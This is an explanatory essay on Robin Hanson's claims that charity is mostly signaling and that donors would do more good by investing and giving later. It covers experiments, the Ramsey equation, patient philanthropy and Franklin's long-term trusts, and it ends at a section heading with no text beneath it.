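# Robin Hanson on Charity and Giving Later

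## Why does Hanson think charity is mostly about looking good?

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University. He began in physics, spent nine years working on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and NASA, and finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he has argued that people give to charity largely to look good, and that donors who wanted to do the most good would often invest their money and give it away later. Much of the response has come from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Hanson has spoken at their events, and he thinks his account of ordinary donors applies to much of their behavior too.

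### The talk at Berkeley

In 2013 Hanson presented his claim about motives to a group of charity donors at the Berkeley Faculty Club. Paul Christiano, who wrote the blog Rational Altruist, organized the event. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013), Hanson listed many things people could do to make their donations more effective. He said almost nobody does any of them, so people can't care much about charity and must mainly be trying to look good. His listeners probably thought that coming to a talk on efficient charity made them exceptions, but he told them this was unlikely.

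Alexander reported two items from the list in detail. One was to invest the money and donate it shortly before death. Hanson thinks people refuse to do this because they would miss out on the social benefits of having given. The other was to give everything to the single most effective charity. An ordinary donor's gift is too small to change how badly a charity needs the next dollar, so the charity that was best for the first dollar is still best for the last. Splitting the money makes more sense for someone who wants to show concern about many things. Alexander guessed that most people would warm more to someone who had saved a thousand dogs and one cat than to someone who had saved two thousand dogs.

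He had doubts about the arithmetic of waiting but admitted that the psychology fit him. When he thought of giving a single lump sum at the end of his life, he felt that he needed to be a good person before then. He also remembered turning down an approach from an efficient-charity group because he felt he got credit only for sacrifices he could count. It isn't obvious whose credit he wanted, but much of what he described sounds more like protecting his own opinion of himself than trying to impress other people.

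The argument, at least as Alexander told it, also overlooked that people who have never heard of a better way to give won't use it, whatever their motives.

### Puzzles, and a motive that fits them

Hanson's fuller case is in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), which he wrote with Kevin Simler, a writer and software engineer. He explained its method to 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers that do good, in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018). He and Simler take an area of life, state the motive that people usually profess there, and collect behavior that this motive explains badly. They then propose another motive that explains more of the behavior, and conclude that it is the stronger one. The professed motive still plays a smaller part. Hanson compares it to the excuse that the dog ate the homework, which works only because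 dogs sometimes do eat homework. He does not accuse most people of lying. He thinks that humans watch each other for bad motives and are poor actors, so the safest way to profess a good motive is to believe in it.

The official motive for charity is helping, which makes some common behavior puzzling. Few donors look up whether a charity works, and charities often have no data on this to show them. Well-paid lawyers volunteer to serve soup, even though an hour's earnings would hire several people to do it. Young people are the most eager to donate time and money, although skill, savings and judgment peak around age 40 or 50.

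Hanson's alternative explanation is that donors want to show empathy by acting when they see someone in need. This is a form of signaling, which means giving something up to show others a quality they value. Here, donors show that they would be useful allies. Wiblin asked why people wouldn't rather show that they are clever at helping. Hanson replied that a friend in trouble will tell you what he needs, so he mainly wants you to respond. Someone who helps whoever in the world needs it most would make a poor friend, because their friends will hardly ever be the people most in need. Signaling also fits young people's eagerness to help, since people form most of their friendships, marriages and working relationships early. It fits the concern about fraud too, because giving to a fraudulent charity makes donors look gullible, whereas they still look kind if the charity is merely inefficient.

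The notes in *Book Summaries* collect figures and experiments from the book's chapter on charity. Americans send only 13 percent of their private giving to the world's poor, where it would do the most good. Up to 95 percent of donations follow a request, and only around 1 percent are anonymous. The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many donors give their names only on a form that a bookkeeper reads. In one study, people would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. In others, they gave more when watched, even by a pair of stylized cartoon eyes. When the psychologist Vladas Griskevicius put subjects in a romantic frame of mind, they said they were more willing to do conspicuous good deeds, such as teaching underprivileged children, but no more willing to take shorter showers.

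The Griskevicius result is the most useful of these to Hanson, because a general mood of kindness ought to have raised both kinds of good deed. However, Griskevicius measured stated intentions, not actual gifts. The bird result is hard to explain if donors maximize the good they do, but it is little evidence that they give to impress an audience, since someone who cannot picture 200,000 birds will name the same sum with or without one.

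Chapman, Valenzuela and Vohs (2024), in *More than just your name*, found that observers take a public gift, compared with an anonymous one, as a sign that the donor wants to impress others. They also take it as a sign of altruism. So a donor who gives in public still gets some of the credit that Hanson thinks he wants, even though observers suspect his motives.

### Deciding now and paying later

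The best experimental evidence comes from *Time inconsistent charitable giving* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2021). Subjects visited a laboratory twice, a week apart. On the first visit, they all saw the same presentation about the charity GiveDirectly and decided whether to give it $5. The money would come out of that day's participation fee for 179 subjects and out of the following week's fee for the other 173, with no further decision to make. In the first group, 31 percent chose to give, compared with 45 percent in the second.

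The two economists explain the gap by the timing of esteem. Say the gift costs the donor 1 and brings a private satisfaction v when the charity gets the money. Let M be the extra regard the donor enjoys when an onlooker, here the experimenter, sees a yes instead of a no. Someone who pays immediately will give if v + M is at least 1, that is, if

v ≥ 1 − M.

With a week's delay, the donor discounts both the cost and the satisfaction by a factor δ, which is 1 or a little less. The regard arrives today, undiscounted, and a fraction β of it comes round again at the second visit. The condition is now δv + M + δβM ≥ δ, which rearranges to

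v ≥ 1 − M(1/δ + β).

If M stays at 0.2, with δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the satisfaction a donor needs falls from 0.8 to 0.7, so more people meet the requirement. If M is zero, both conditions reduce to v ≥ 1 and the delay makes no difference.

The first experiment supports Hanson, but it isn't enough on its own. Donors who privately feel good about deciding to give would behave the same way with nobody watching, and Andreoni and Serra-Garcia allow for a version of their model in which donors want to look good to themselves. They also grant that ordinary impatience could be part of the effect. Their third experiment is stronger evidence that donors care how they look to others. When they announced people's initial decisions publicly, more subjects agreed to give in advance and then declined when the gift came due.

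Hanson told the Berkeley audience that few donors wait because waiting forfeits the credit, but the results don't fit this explanation well. In the laboratory, people got the credit when they decided to give, and the delay made them *more* willing. Delayed giving is not rare outside the laboratory either. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia note that bequests made up 9 percent of total American giving in 2018, and that 12.7 percent of individual giving passes through donor-advised funds, accounts that donors pay into now and distribute to charities later. Hanson offered a partial answer when he told Wiblin and Harris that a donor who created some institution to bind himself might well seem more caring, because onlookers doubt that he will ever pay. There is little room for that doubt when the delay is a week and $5 is already promised out of a fee the experimenter controls, but much more when the delay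 is fifty years. The experiment therefore supports his view that image matters to donors, but narrows his claim about waiting to promises that nobody can check.

### Marginal charity

We would expect donors who want credit to neglect any form of help that looks like ordinary self-interest, even if it requires little sacrifice. In *Marginal charity*, Hanson (2012) describes what he thinks is one such form. People and firms choose prices, qualities, locations and so on to suit themselves, but he points out that their best choice for themselves is seldom the best for the world. He advises them to move each choice slightly in the direction that helps others.

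If someone starts from the choice that is best for them and shifts it by a small amount d to help others, their own loss is roughly proportional to d². The original choice was not the best one for everyone else, so others' gain is roughly proportional to d. Suppose the loss is d² and the gain is 10d. At d = 1, the chooser loses 1 and others gain 10, a ratio of 10. At d = 0.1, the chooser loses 0.01 and others gain 1, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as d shrinks towards zero, which no conventional charity can match.

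Hanson's standard example is a developer whose profit-maximizing building has 12 stories, when the city would be better off with 14. Adding a thirteenth story would cost the developer very little, but it would earn no admiration, since nobody can tell that a purely selfish developer would have stopped at 12. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Marginal charity* entry, Simler and Hanson suspect that marginal charity has never caught on because a moral signal has to involve a visible sacrifice.

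Wiblin suggested a plainer explanation to Hanson, that the gains from marginal charity are too small to bother with. The example above supports this. Suppose a specialized charity turns each unit of cost into 50 units of benefit. Shifting beyond d = 0.1 is then a mistake, because each further unit of cost yields less than 50 units of benefit. A donor with one unit to spend would put 0.01 into the shift, for a benefit of 1, and give the other 0.99 to the charity, for a benefit of 49.5. Marginal charity would therefore supply only about 2 percent of the total benefit, despite its higher benefit per unit of cost.

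Hanson answered that people make thousands of choices a day and can settle many of them once with a general policy, such as leaving for work before the traffic peaks or being a little nicer to everyone. With fifty choices like the one in the example, the shifts cost 0.5 in total and produce 50, while the 0.5 left for the charity produces 25. He added that most people give away only a tiny percentage of their income, so the help they could provide this way would rival their donations and cost them less. That seems right for the average household but is less persuasive for someone who already gives a large share of income to an excellent charity. Hanson accepted that for a person devoted to altruism, these shifts would be a small part of the total.

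The mathematics also assumes that a person's payoff changes smoothly near their best choice, and that they know which direction of change helps others. A commuter who leaves five minutes later to ease the traffic, and so misses a meeting, loses far more than d². Knowing which way to shift a price takes some economics. These are ordinary reasons for neglecting marginal charity that don't involve vanity.

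### GiveWell's answer and the rival explanations

In 2009 GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few with the best evidence, responded to a post by Hanson about Alex Grass, the founder of the Rite Aid drugstore chain. Hanson had written that Grass did his real good by building a business, and that the hospital wings and lecture halls he later paid for were wasteful signals to his own social circle. GiveWell agreed with much of this and added that donors prefer to give locally, even in rich communities, and that both donors and charities resist the idea of triage. It also said that hedge fund managers, though analytical in their work, choose charities based on social events, and that charities act as if donors were their clients. But GiveWell denied that any of this excuses a person from giving, and argued that anyone who claims no charity helps must engage with the evidence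 for the best ones.

Hanson's claim is about why people give, so finding that a few charities do a lot of good doesn't refute it. If anything, he could cite the fact that most donors ignore well-tested charities as another puzzle his claim helps explain.

Wiblin also suggested that donors may simply not know better, since many people become teachers or doctors in the honest belief that it is the best way to help. Hanson replied that error alone should push people in different directions, so it cannot explain why they lean consistently one way. He added that some ignorance looks deliberate, citing a study of patients facing surgery with a few percent risk of death, only 8 percent of whom would pay $50 to learn the death rates of local surgeons and hospitals. For charity, the review *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* cites several papers whose subjects were reluctant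 to pay for information about costs and benefits, or even avoided it, but warns that more than one motive could explain this.

That reluctance may come from not knowing how much charities differ. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, report expert estimates that the most effective charities are at least 100 times as effective as the average one. A donor who thinks decent charities are all about equally effective has no reason to spend $50 or an afternoon comparing them. A mistaken belief like this produces a steady bias without any hidden motive.

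Others say that people give because it feels good. Hanson doesn't deny that it does, but he says that "it's fun" never explains much, because one can still ask why we evolved to find this sort of thing fun. The blogger Artir Kel objected to this appeal to evolution in a 21,000-word review of the book, arguing that an evolutionary account of a behavior doesn't justify claims about an individual's motives. Kel accepted most of the book's facts but offered other reasons for them: donors want to give back to their community, or had a bad experience, or suspect that money sent abroad never reaches the poor.

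Hanson (2018), in *A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, called such explanations ad hoc. One can always invent a separate reason for each puzzle, but the probabilities multiply. Three independent assumptions with a probability of 0.7 each have a joint probability of about 0.34, so a single motive with a probability of 0.4 that explains all three puzzles is more likely at the outset. Kel (2018), in *Ad hoc explanations*, accepted the reasoning but rejected the probabilities. Kel considered the assumptions close to certain because they are old, general truths, such as that people care about their friends and family. At 0.95 each, three of them have a joint probability of 0.86. Kel also denied that one of the puzzles exists, arguing that donors mean to help particular people, and do, and never set out to do the most good for anyone anywhere. Hanson answered that most donors will say the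 point of their charity is to help others. Both statements can be true, and if they are, giving to the local hospital is not evidence of a hidden motive.

The complaint that signaling can explain anything is harder to answer. Wiblin observed that signaling could explain the opposite behavior just as easily, and Hanson conceded that loose theories, including his own, fit almost any pattern until one gets into the details. For example, GiveWell's list includes foundations that try to exist forever as monuments to their founders, while Hanson sees donors who won't wait as being in a hurry for credit. A theory that explains both behaviors needs to specify in advance which one to expect, and where. Hanson acknowledged to Kel that he and Simler had not proven that hidden motives are central, but had tried to make the idea plausible by showing that it applied across ten areas of life.

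### Effective altruism as a youth movement

Hanson assumes that effective altruists are like everyone else until something shows otherwise, even though they seem to be an exception because they look up the evidence. In 2015, after speaking at one of their conferences, he described effective altruism as a youth movement, and he has kept to that description since. He wrote that its core position is the usual one among the young, that their elders have run things badly and a new generation deserves to take over. In his view, its members would rather found new organizations than reform old ones. They trust their own judgment of what counts as careful reasoning, even where outside experts disagree, as they do about the dangers of AI. They also make lifetime commitments so that their older selves can't back out.

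Hanson also accused effective altruists of exaggerating how much charities differ, citing data from the economist Eva Vivalt, but he backed off within days. Her data compared only different ways of achieving the same effect, while effective altruists expect the largest differences to be between kinds of goals.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Hanson said that young people would spend decades working their way up in an established field but can start at the top of a new one, provided that older and more experienced people don't follow them in. He suggested that this explains effective altruism's private vocabulary and "suspicious obsession with internal conversation." Wiblin said this didn't match his impression of the movement, and pointed to its respect for earlier work such as evidence-based policy. When Wiblin pressed him on how many effective altruists are sincere, Hanson declined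 to guess. He said that some people do care more than others, and that some are what he calls sincere nerds, who can't play the social game of professing one thing while doing another and so settle for doing what they profess.

This is weak evidence about motives, because the young are usually the first to take up a new idea, good or bad, so the membership would be young whatever its motives. A count of capable older applicants turned away would be stronger evidence, but Hanson didn't offer one. His inference about timing is better supported. He argued that the protesters of the 1960s changed little at the time and had their influence decades later, when they held senior positions and still trusted one another. He thinks effective altruists should expect the same and admit that their early projects will mostly accomplish little beyond the bonds they form. He doesn't think they will admit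 this, because a movement recruits by promising to change the world now.

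## Would donors do more good by investing and giving later in life?

When Hanson accuses donors of being in a hurry for credit, he assumes they would do more good by waiting. In the simplest version of his advice, donors invest the money and give it away near the end of their lives, so they don't need a fund that outlives them.

Whether this works depends partly on two rates. The real return, r, is the yearly percentage gain on an investment after inflation. The growth rate, g, is the yearly percentage by which an economy's output rises after inflation. Let G₀ be the good a dollar does today and G_T the good a dollar will do in T years. A dollar invested for T years becomes (1 + r)^T dollars, so waiting does more good if

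(1 + r)^T × G_T > G₀.

*When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, describes a hypothetical $100 million fund and a $100 treatment that relieves one person's symptoms for a year. The fund could treat 1 million people now. At a real return of 3 percent, it could treat 1.03 million next year, or 4 million in just under fifty years. The treatment's price is constant in this example, so G_T equals G₀ and any positive return passes the test, but most of the dispute with Hanson is about G_T.

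### Returns and growth

According to *Investment and Inefficient Charity*, Hanson said at Berkeley that a donation grows with the economy that receives it, while an investment grows at the rate of return, and that returns had exceeded growth for 3,000 years. Alexander applied this to a $10,000 gift to Ethiopia. If the country's economy grew by 5 percent a year, the gift would make it about $115,000 richer after fifty years. The same money invested at 7 percent would grow to about $300,000.

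No continuous record of returns goes back 3,000 years, but arithmetic makes most of the claim easy to believe. An economy that grew by 1 percent a year for that long would be about nine trillion times its original size. Average growth must therefore have been far below 1 percent, and a lender who reliably earned even 1 percent would have earned more than the economy's growth rate.

Modern economies grow much faster, so the recent figures matter more. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* puts the real return on global shares at about 5.2 percent a year over the last 125 years. Over the last 35 years, the 10th percentile of world income rose by 2.62 percent a year. Future returns may be lower. Peter Hurford, an effective altruist who disagreed with Hanson, expected 3 to 5 percent after allowing for inflation and for the habit of quoting only successful stock markets. Over fifty years, money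 grows 4.4 times at 3 percent and 11.5 times at 5 percent.

### "If More Now, Less Later"

Within days of the talk, Hanson decided his standard had been too strict. In *If More Now, Less Later* (2013), he argued that returns only need to be positive, as long as people's needs are as strong in the future as today. He was answering Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, who thought that helping sick or poorly schooled people produces benefits that grow faster than the economy.

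Hanson starts with someone who chooses to save a dollar. Spending it might also have helped her later, for instance if she had bought medicine or learned a skill. But she must expect saving to help her future self more, because otherwise it would leave her worse off both now and later. The same goes for anyone who could borrow another dollar and chooses not to. A donor who invests a dollar and gives such a person the proceeds later will therefore help her future self more than if he had given her the dollar today, even after counting every lasting effect of what she would have bought.

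This establishes a tradeoff, but it doesn't show that the later help is worth more. The saver gives something up today to get more later, and at the last dollar she saves, the two are about equally valuable to her. Hanson reaches his conclusion by also assuming that the donor cares as much about the future as about the present, and that need will not fall. The second assumption amounts to setting G_T equal to G₀, as in the $100 treatment example.

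A recipient with access to the same investments could save the gift herself. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people who put it all in an index fund that returns 7 percent a year. After a century they have $8.68 trillion, exactly what the philanthropist would have had by investing it the same way. But they could have spent the money sooner, and Bouchard concludes that if they preferred to do so, it was probably better for them.

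Other recipients can earn more on the money than the donor can. In *When should an effective altruist donate?*, the philosopher William MacAskill cites studies that found annual returns of 30 to 39 percent on unconditional cash transfers and 7 to 48 percent on iron roofs. A recipient who earns 30 percent on $100 has $130 a year later. If the donor instead invested the $100 at 5 percent, he could give her only $105 at that point. The early gift leaves her better off both now and a year later.

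Hanson made an exception for people who save nothing and borrow as much as they can, but that may describe many of the people the best charities try to reach. He accepted that a donor might want to help such a person now, or lend her the money. He added that if other people are in the same position later, a larger fund will help more of them. That may well be true, but his argument about savers doesn't support it, because the comparison is now between two different people. It depends on whether the second will be as poor and as cheap to help as the first.

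### Why high returns to the poor don't settle it

Christiano and MacAskill argue that a gift's high return to a poor family doesn't last, so giving now may not do more good than investing, even if the gift earns 30 percent at first and the stock market earns 5 percent. An investor can reinvest each year's gain in the best investment available. A family that profits from a new roof spends much of the gain on other things, and so do the people it buys from. The benefit spreads out until it grows only as fast as the world economy, about 2.25 percent a year by MacAskill's estimate.

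Suppose the benefits of a gift grow by 20 percent a year for ten years and by 2 percent a year after that, while investments return 5 percent. A dollar given today produces benefits worth $13.70 after fifty years. If the donor invests the dollar for ten years before giving it, the gift still gets its ten years of rapid growth, and the benefits at the fifty-year mark are worth $18.30. Waiting produces about a third more, even though the poor at first earn four times the market return.

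A gift therefore produces the early burst of growth whenever the donor makes it, so the burst is a reason to give sooner only if later gifts produce a smaller one. In this example, the burst would have to shrink by about 3 percent a year to cancel the gain from waiting.

### Are the best opportunities running out?

Hassenfeld, who spoke alongside Hanson at Berkeley, argued that the best giving opportunities are becoming scarcer. In the 1960s, childhood vaccination and iodized salt did an enormous amount of good for very little money. By 2013, he said, 80 percent of children were vaccinated, and the rest usually missed out because of something like a war, not a lack of funds. Most places that had been short of iodine were now getting it. He hoped that malaria would also be largely dealt with, and thought donors might then never find a charity as good as the one that hands out bed nets.

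On Alexander's figures, charity would have to become half as effective over fifty years to cancel the gain from waiting. He thought this was a demanding condition, but it requires a decline of only 1.4 percent a year, and charity's effectiveness has at times fallen much faster. MacAskill calculates that eradicating smallpox cost at most $27 per life saved, while saving a life with bed nets costs about $3,500. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate, though, so the comparison exaggerates the decline.

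The recent record gives Hassenfeld less support. In a comment under *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, its author points out that GiveWell rated three charities 5 to 10 times as effective as cash transfers in 2015, and seven charities 5 to 15 times as effective by 2018. Bouchard, writing in December 2025, quotes a GiveWell estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life saved, close to the figure MacAskill used several years earlier. GiveWell has changed its methods, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they don't suggest that good opportunities are disappearing faster than investments grow.

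Bouchard expects the cost of saving a life to rise steeply in the long run. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million. Then $10 billion spent today would save about 1.8 million lives, and the same money invested for a century at 7 percent would save fewer than 1.2 million. This would require the cost to rise by about 7.5 percent a year for a century. Bouchard admits that the result is very sensitive to assumptions about growth in poor countries. A reader replied that waiting can still do more good if just one large region stays poor, which bad government makes quite likely.

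### Paying to recruit donors

In *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, Hurford proposed recruiting more donors as a use of money that might keep compounding. His imaginary donor earns $50,000 a year and sets aside a tenth of it for seventy years. Invested at 5 percent, the money grows to $3.2 million. Members of Giving What We Can pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. If recruiting a committed member costs $10,000, the $3.2 million would recruit 320.

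Spending the money as it comes in pays for recruiting only one member every two years. Hurford puts the total after seventy years at 45 members, although that rate gives 35. But the recruits also spend a tenth of their income on recruiting, so the group doubles every two years and passes 17 billion members by the end of the seventy years.

Hurford knew that this was impossible, since there aren't that many people, and expected recruiting to get harder before long. Doubling every two years means growing by 41 percent a year, which no movement can sustain once it has reached the people who are easiest to persuade. Giving What We Can had just over 3,500 members when MacAskill wrote his paper. The argument therefore only shows that donors should pay for recruitment as long as it beats the return on investments. Recruitment could be a very good use of the first few million dollars, but that doesn't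 mean donors should hurry to give the rest.

MacAskill, who co-founded Giving What We Can, adds that donations to the group compound only if the new donors put some of their money back into recruitment. By its own most cautious estimate, the group raises $6 for its recommended charities for every dollar it receives. If all of that went to fighting poverty, a donor would get the same multiplier by giving later. MacAskill reports that a significant part of it goes back into recruitment.

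### Learning, and changing one's mind

In *The best reason to give later* (2013), Christiano argued that donors have a better reason to wait than earning interest, which is that they will probably soon know of much better opportunities than they do now. MacAskill's figures support this view. He notes that investing for thirty years at 5 percent multiplies a donor's money by only 4.3, while some programs do tens or hundreds of times as much good as others. For example, the US government spends about $7 million to save one more life at home, 2,000 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets.

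But donors who wait to learn more rely on others to fund the research, and if they all wait, nobody will. Christiano therefore made an exception for the few activities that produce most of the learning, which he wanted donors to fund immediately. Hanson accepted that people learn from their early gifts, but thought they could start giving when they were older, since experience would help them learn faster.

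Waiting for a better opportunity can make sense even while the existing ones get worse. In an example of MacAskill's, the best charity today has a value of 1, and this falls by 20 percent a year. Each year there is also a 10 percent chance that an opportunity worth 2 will turn up. After seven years the chance that one has appeared is 52 percent, so a donor who waits for it can expect a value of 2 × 0.52 = 1.04, which is slightly better than giving now, before counting any interest. The result depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which MacAskill made up. If the chance is 5 percent, the donor has to be willing to wait fourteen years for waiting to be better than giving now.

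A donor who waits may also lose interest in giving, or lose tax relief. In Britain, for example, the government's top-up to a gift cannot exceed the income tax the donor paid over the previous four years, so a huge gift at retirement may not get the full top-up. MacAskill thinks a donor-advised fund solves most of this, because the donor gets the tax relief on paying in and can't take the money back. The fund doesn't stop an older donor from choosing different charities. MacAskill would trust that choice if it came from careful thought, but not if the donor had grown rich and decided that the rich have no great duty to give.

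### Being paid for other people's impatience

The economics researcher Philip Trammell strengthened the case for waiting in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, which measures how much less people value a benefit only because it comes later. Impatient people won't save unless they are compensated for waiting, so part of the market return compensates them for the delay. Donors who don't mind waiting earn that part of the return too. This is the basis of what Trammell calls patient philanthropy, giving by donors who value benefits equally whenever they occur.

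Vivalt, in *Give Later*, explains her own conversion to this view with an equation named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. When incomes grow at the rate g, the good that a dollar does falls by about ηg a year. Invested money grows at the rate r, so a patient donor gains the difference, δ, for each year of waiting.

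Suppose δ is 2 percent, η is 1 and g is 2 percent, which makes r 4 percent. After fifty years the donor has 7.1 times as much money. Recipients are 2.7 times as rich, so each dollar does 1/2.7 as much good. Waiting therefore multiplies the good done by about 2.6.

Hanson's two conditions are both special cases of this. If η is 1, returns have to exceed growth, as he said at Berkeley. If extra money is as useful to people in the future as it is today, ηg is zero and returns only have to be positive, as he wrote afterwards. With the returns and income growth given in *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, waiting fifty years multiplies the good done by 3.5 if η is 1. The multiple falls to 1.6 if η is 1.59, a value GiveWell sometimes uses. If η is 2, waiting does slightly less good than giving now.

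Trammell's argument is also a reply to Bouchard's point that poor people could invest the money themselves. When the two discussed it in December 2025, Trammell said that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being "more patient than they prefer." Withholding money from a poor woman who wants it now looks paternalistic if the aim is to help her in old age, but it is easier to defend if the aim is to help her great-grandchildren, who have no say in what she spends.

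It is hard to know how much of the return on investments compensates for impatience. *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate* tries to estimate people's discount rate from market returns and growth in 16 countries, with some data going back to 1870, but concludes that the inputs are too uncertain. Part of the return on shares also compensates for risk, which a patient donor bears too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out that people discount the future partly because they might not live to see it. That part of the return is not an extra gain for a donor if the same danger could also kill the recipients.

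Trammell accepts that the cost of helping the poorest may rise faster than investments grow, but says this can't go on forever. Donors could always give to ordinary investors instead, and the cost of making those investors better off rises more slowly than investments grow, because the investors are impatient. This is true, but the wait may outlast everyone now alive. Suppose giving to the poorest does 100 times as much good today as giving to ordinary investors. With a return of 7 percent and a rate of impatience (δ) of 2 percent, as in Trammell's example, a donor who invested and later gave to ordinary investors would have to wait about 240 years to do as much good as by giving to the poorest today.

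Effective altruists have disagreed about whether any of this was new. Max_Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked forum readers for ideas new since 2015, and Michael Dickens suggested Trammell's. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that people had discussed it since before effective altruism began, and that Hanson was a particularly devoted proponent. Trammell answered that he had only seen Hanson require returns to be positive or to exceed growth, and that neither is the same as requiring people to be impatient. He seems to be right about what Hanson published. For example, if δ is zero, η is 1, and growth and returns are both 2 percent, returns are positive but a donor gains nothing by waiting. Others remembered hearing the point in private, or from Christiano around 2014, so Trammell may not have been the first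 to think of it.

### When to stop waiting

If waiting a year is better now, it may be better every year, and then the money never reaches anyone. Hanson's advice avoids this problem because the donor eventually dies. For those who could wait longer, the answer depends on η. If η is above 1, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* finds that there is a best date to give. By then the gift is so large compared with the recipients' incomes that making it larger would do little good.

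A donor can also spend the money gradually. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* gives a formula, which goes back to Ramsey's work in 1928, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

r − (r − δ)/η,

where δ is now the donor's own discount rate. If r is 5.2 percent, η is 1.59 and the donor doesn't discount the future at all, the share is 1.9 percent a year. If η is exactly 1, the share equals δ, so a donor who doesn't discount the future would never spend anything.

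Trammell told Bouchard that waiting is probably worthwhile until patient donors control a large share of all the money meant for the same people. One person's savings will almost never reach that share within a lifetime, so on this view most donors should wait until they are old, unless an unusually good opportunity comes along first.

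## Could a charitable fund grow for centuries?

A donor who wants more growth than one lifetime allows needs a fund that outlives him. Hanson took this idea furthest in a 2008 post on discount rates, quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*. Money that earns 2 percent a year for 12,000 years multiplies by about 10^103. Hanson assumed only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone would be there to receive it, which still gives an expected multiple of about a googol, or 10^100. He asked anyone who wasn't eager to help people in the distant future on such terms, "how can you claim to care the tiniest bit about them?" He suspected that people who worry about far-off generations mainly want to control them and have them admire our foresight.

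In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, Hanson makes the same point by imagining a hole in space that leads to another Earth and turns each gold coin we toss through it into a million. He asks how tempted readers would be to toss food through, and how small the multiplier would have to be before they stopped. Then he makes the hole more like the future. It works only one time in a thousand, but then delivers a thousand times as much, and we can't see the people on the other side. Multiplying a report on one of their problems doesn't help them, because a million copies are no more useful than one.

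The parable leaves out the trustees, courts and governments that would handle the money in the meantime. The inference about caring also assumes, like the Berkeley talk, that people have heard of the option.

### Franklin's two hundred years

Hanson's best example is Benjamin Franklin. A French author had mocked American optimism with a story about a man who leaves money to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. Franklin liked the idea, and when he died in 1790 he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to apprentices starting businesses. According to Sitkoff's *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (2005), Franklin directed the cities to let the money grow for 100 years, spend most of it on public purposes, and let the rest grow for another 100.

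By 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's held $2.3 million. Hanson calculates that, after inflation, Boston's had grown 76-fold, or 2.2 percent a year, and Philadelphia's 35-fold, or 1.8 percent a year. Franklin had expected each fund to reach about £4 million, some 4,000 times his gift.

Hanson's rates don't account for the spending at the halfway point, so they understate what the investments earned. If the cities spent three-quarters of the money at that point, the true returns were about 2.9 percent in Boston and 2.5 percent in Philadelphia.

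A reader of Hanson's blog objected that £1,000 was a far larger part of the American economy in Franklin's day. A gift of the same share would now be about $380 million, so even Boston's fund had lost almost 99 percent of its relative size. Most of that fall reflects population growth, from about 4 million people to hundreds of millions. Compared with average income, Boston's fund roughly held its value and Philadelphia's lost about half. If a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, the money left in 1990 could do no more good than Franklin's original gifts. Any gain from waiting came from what the cities spent at the halfway point.

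### The law and the dead

Hanson wondered why nobody had copied Franklin. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, showed him that several people had, and Hanson wrote about them in *Let Us Give To Future*.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his £600,000 to grow until all his living male descendants had died. Parliament feared that his heirs would become rich enough to buy seats in the House of Commons, so it banned such schemes. But according to Sitkoff, the fund held less than a million pounds after nearly sixty years of growth, lawsuits and fees. In the twentieth century, the New York lawyer Jonathan Holdeen put $2.8 million into trusts meant to last 500 or 1,000 years. An economist testified that the trusts would end up owning the world. The courts let them stand but made them pay out their income every year, which ended the compounding. Anna C. Mott's smaller fund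 did better. Her thousand dollars became $215,000 for Toledo, Ohio, in 2002, a gain of about 5.5 percent a year before inflation if it ran for the full hundred years.

Hanson concluded that many people are willing to give to the distant future but that the law prevents them. This seems to conflict with his 2008 suggestion that nobody cares about the distant future.

The law restricts such funds less than he implies, at least in the United States. Sitkoff notes that charitable trusts are exempt from the two main rules that limit how long a private trust can last and accumulate income, although Holdeen's case shows that a court may still intervene. Private trusts can now also last indefinitely, or nearly so, in 28 states, according to The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free*. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) traces the popularity of such trusts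 to a tax exemption that Congress created in 1986, rather than to any new respect for the wishes of the dead. Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad's view that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and thinks even a tolerant country would almost certainly ban it once the funds grew large.

Hanson wants the law to allow such funds. He expects them to raise savings and lower interest rates, so that markets take more account of the distant future. People would consume less at first and more later, and most of what the beneficiaries received would not exist without the donors. He sees little danger that the donors would dominate, because they would be dead and could act only through the instructions they left. That overlooks the trustees, who would be alive and would control a growing share of the world's wealth. Bouchard thinks the funds would almost certainly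 contribute to plutocracy or authoritarian rule.

Hanson has also described these trusts as a deal between generations, in which ancestors invest and their descendants honor them in return. He thinks enforcing such deals would raise welfare as economists usually measure it. A reader replied that this isn't a deal, because people who aren't born yet can't refuse it or negotiate its terms. Descendants are still better off with a conditional gift than with none if the donor would otherwise have spent the money on himself, but if he would have left it to them anyway, the conditions only make them worse off. *The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (2019) goes further and argues that there is no principled case for giving the dead any rights over wealth.

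### How long do endowments last?

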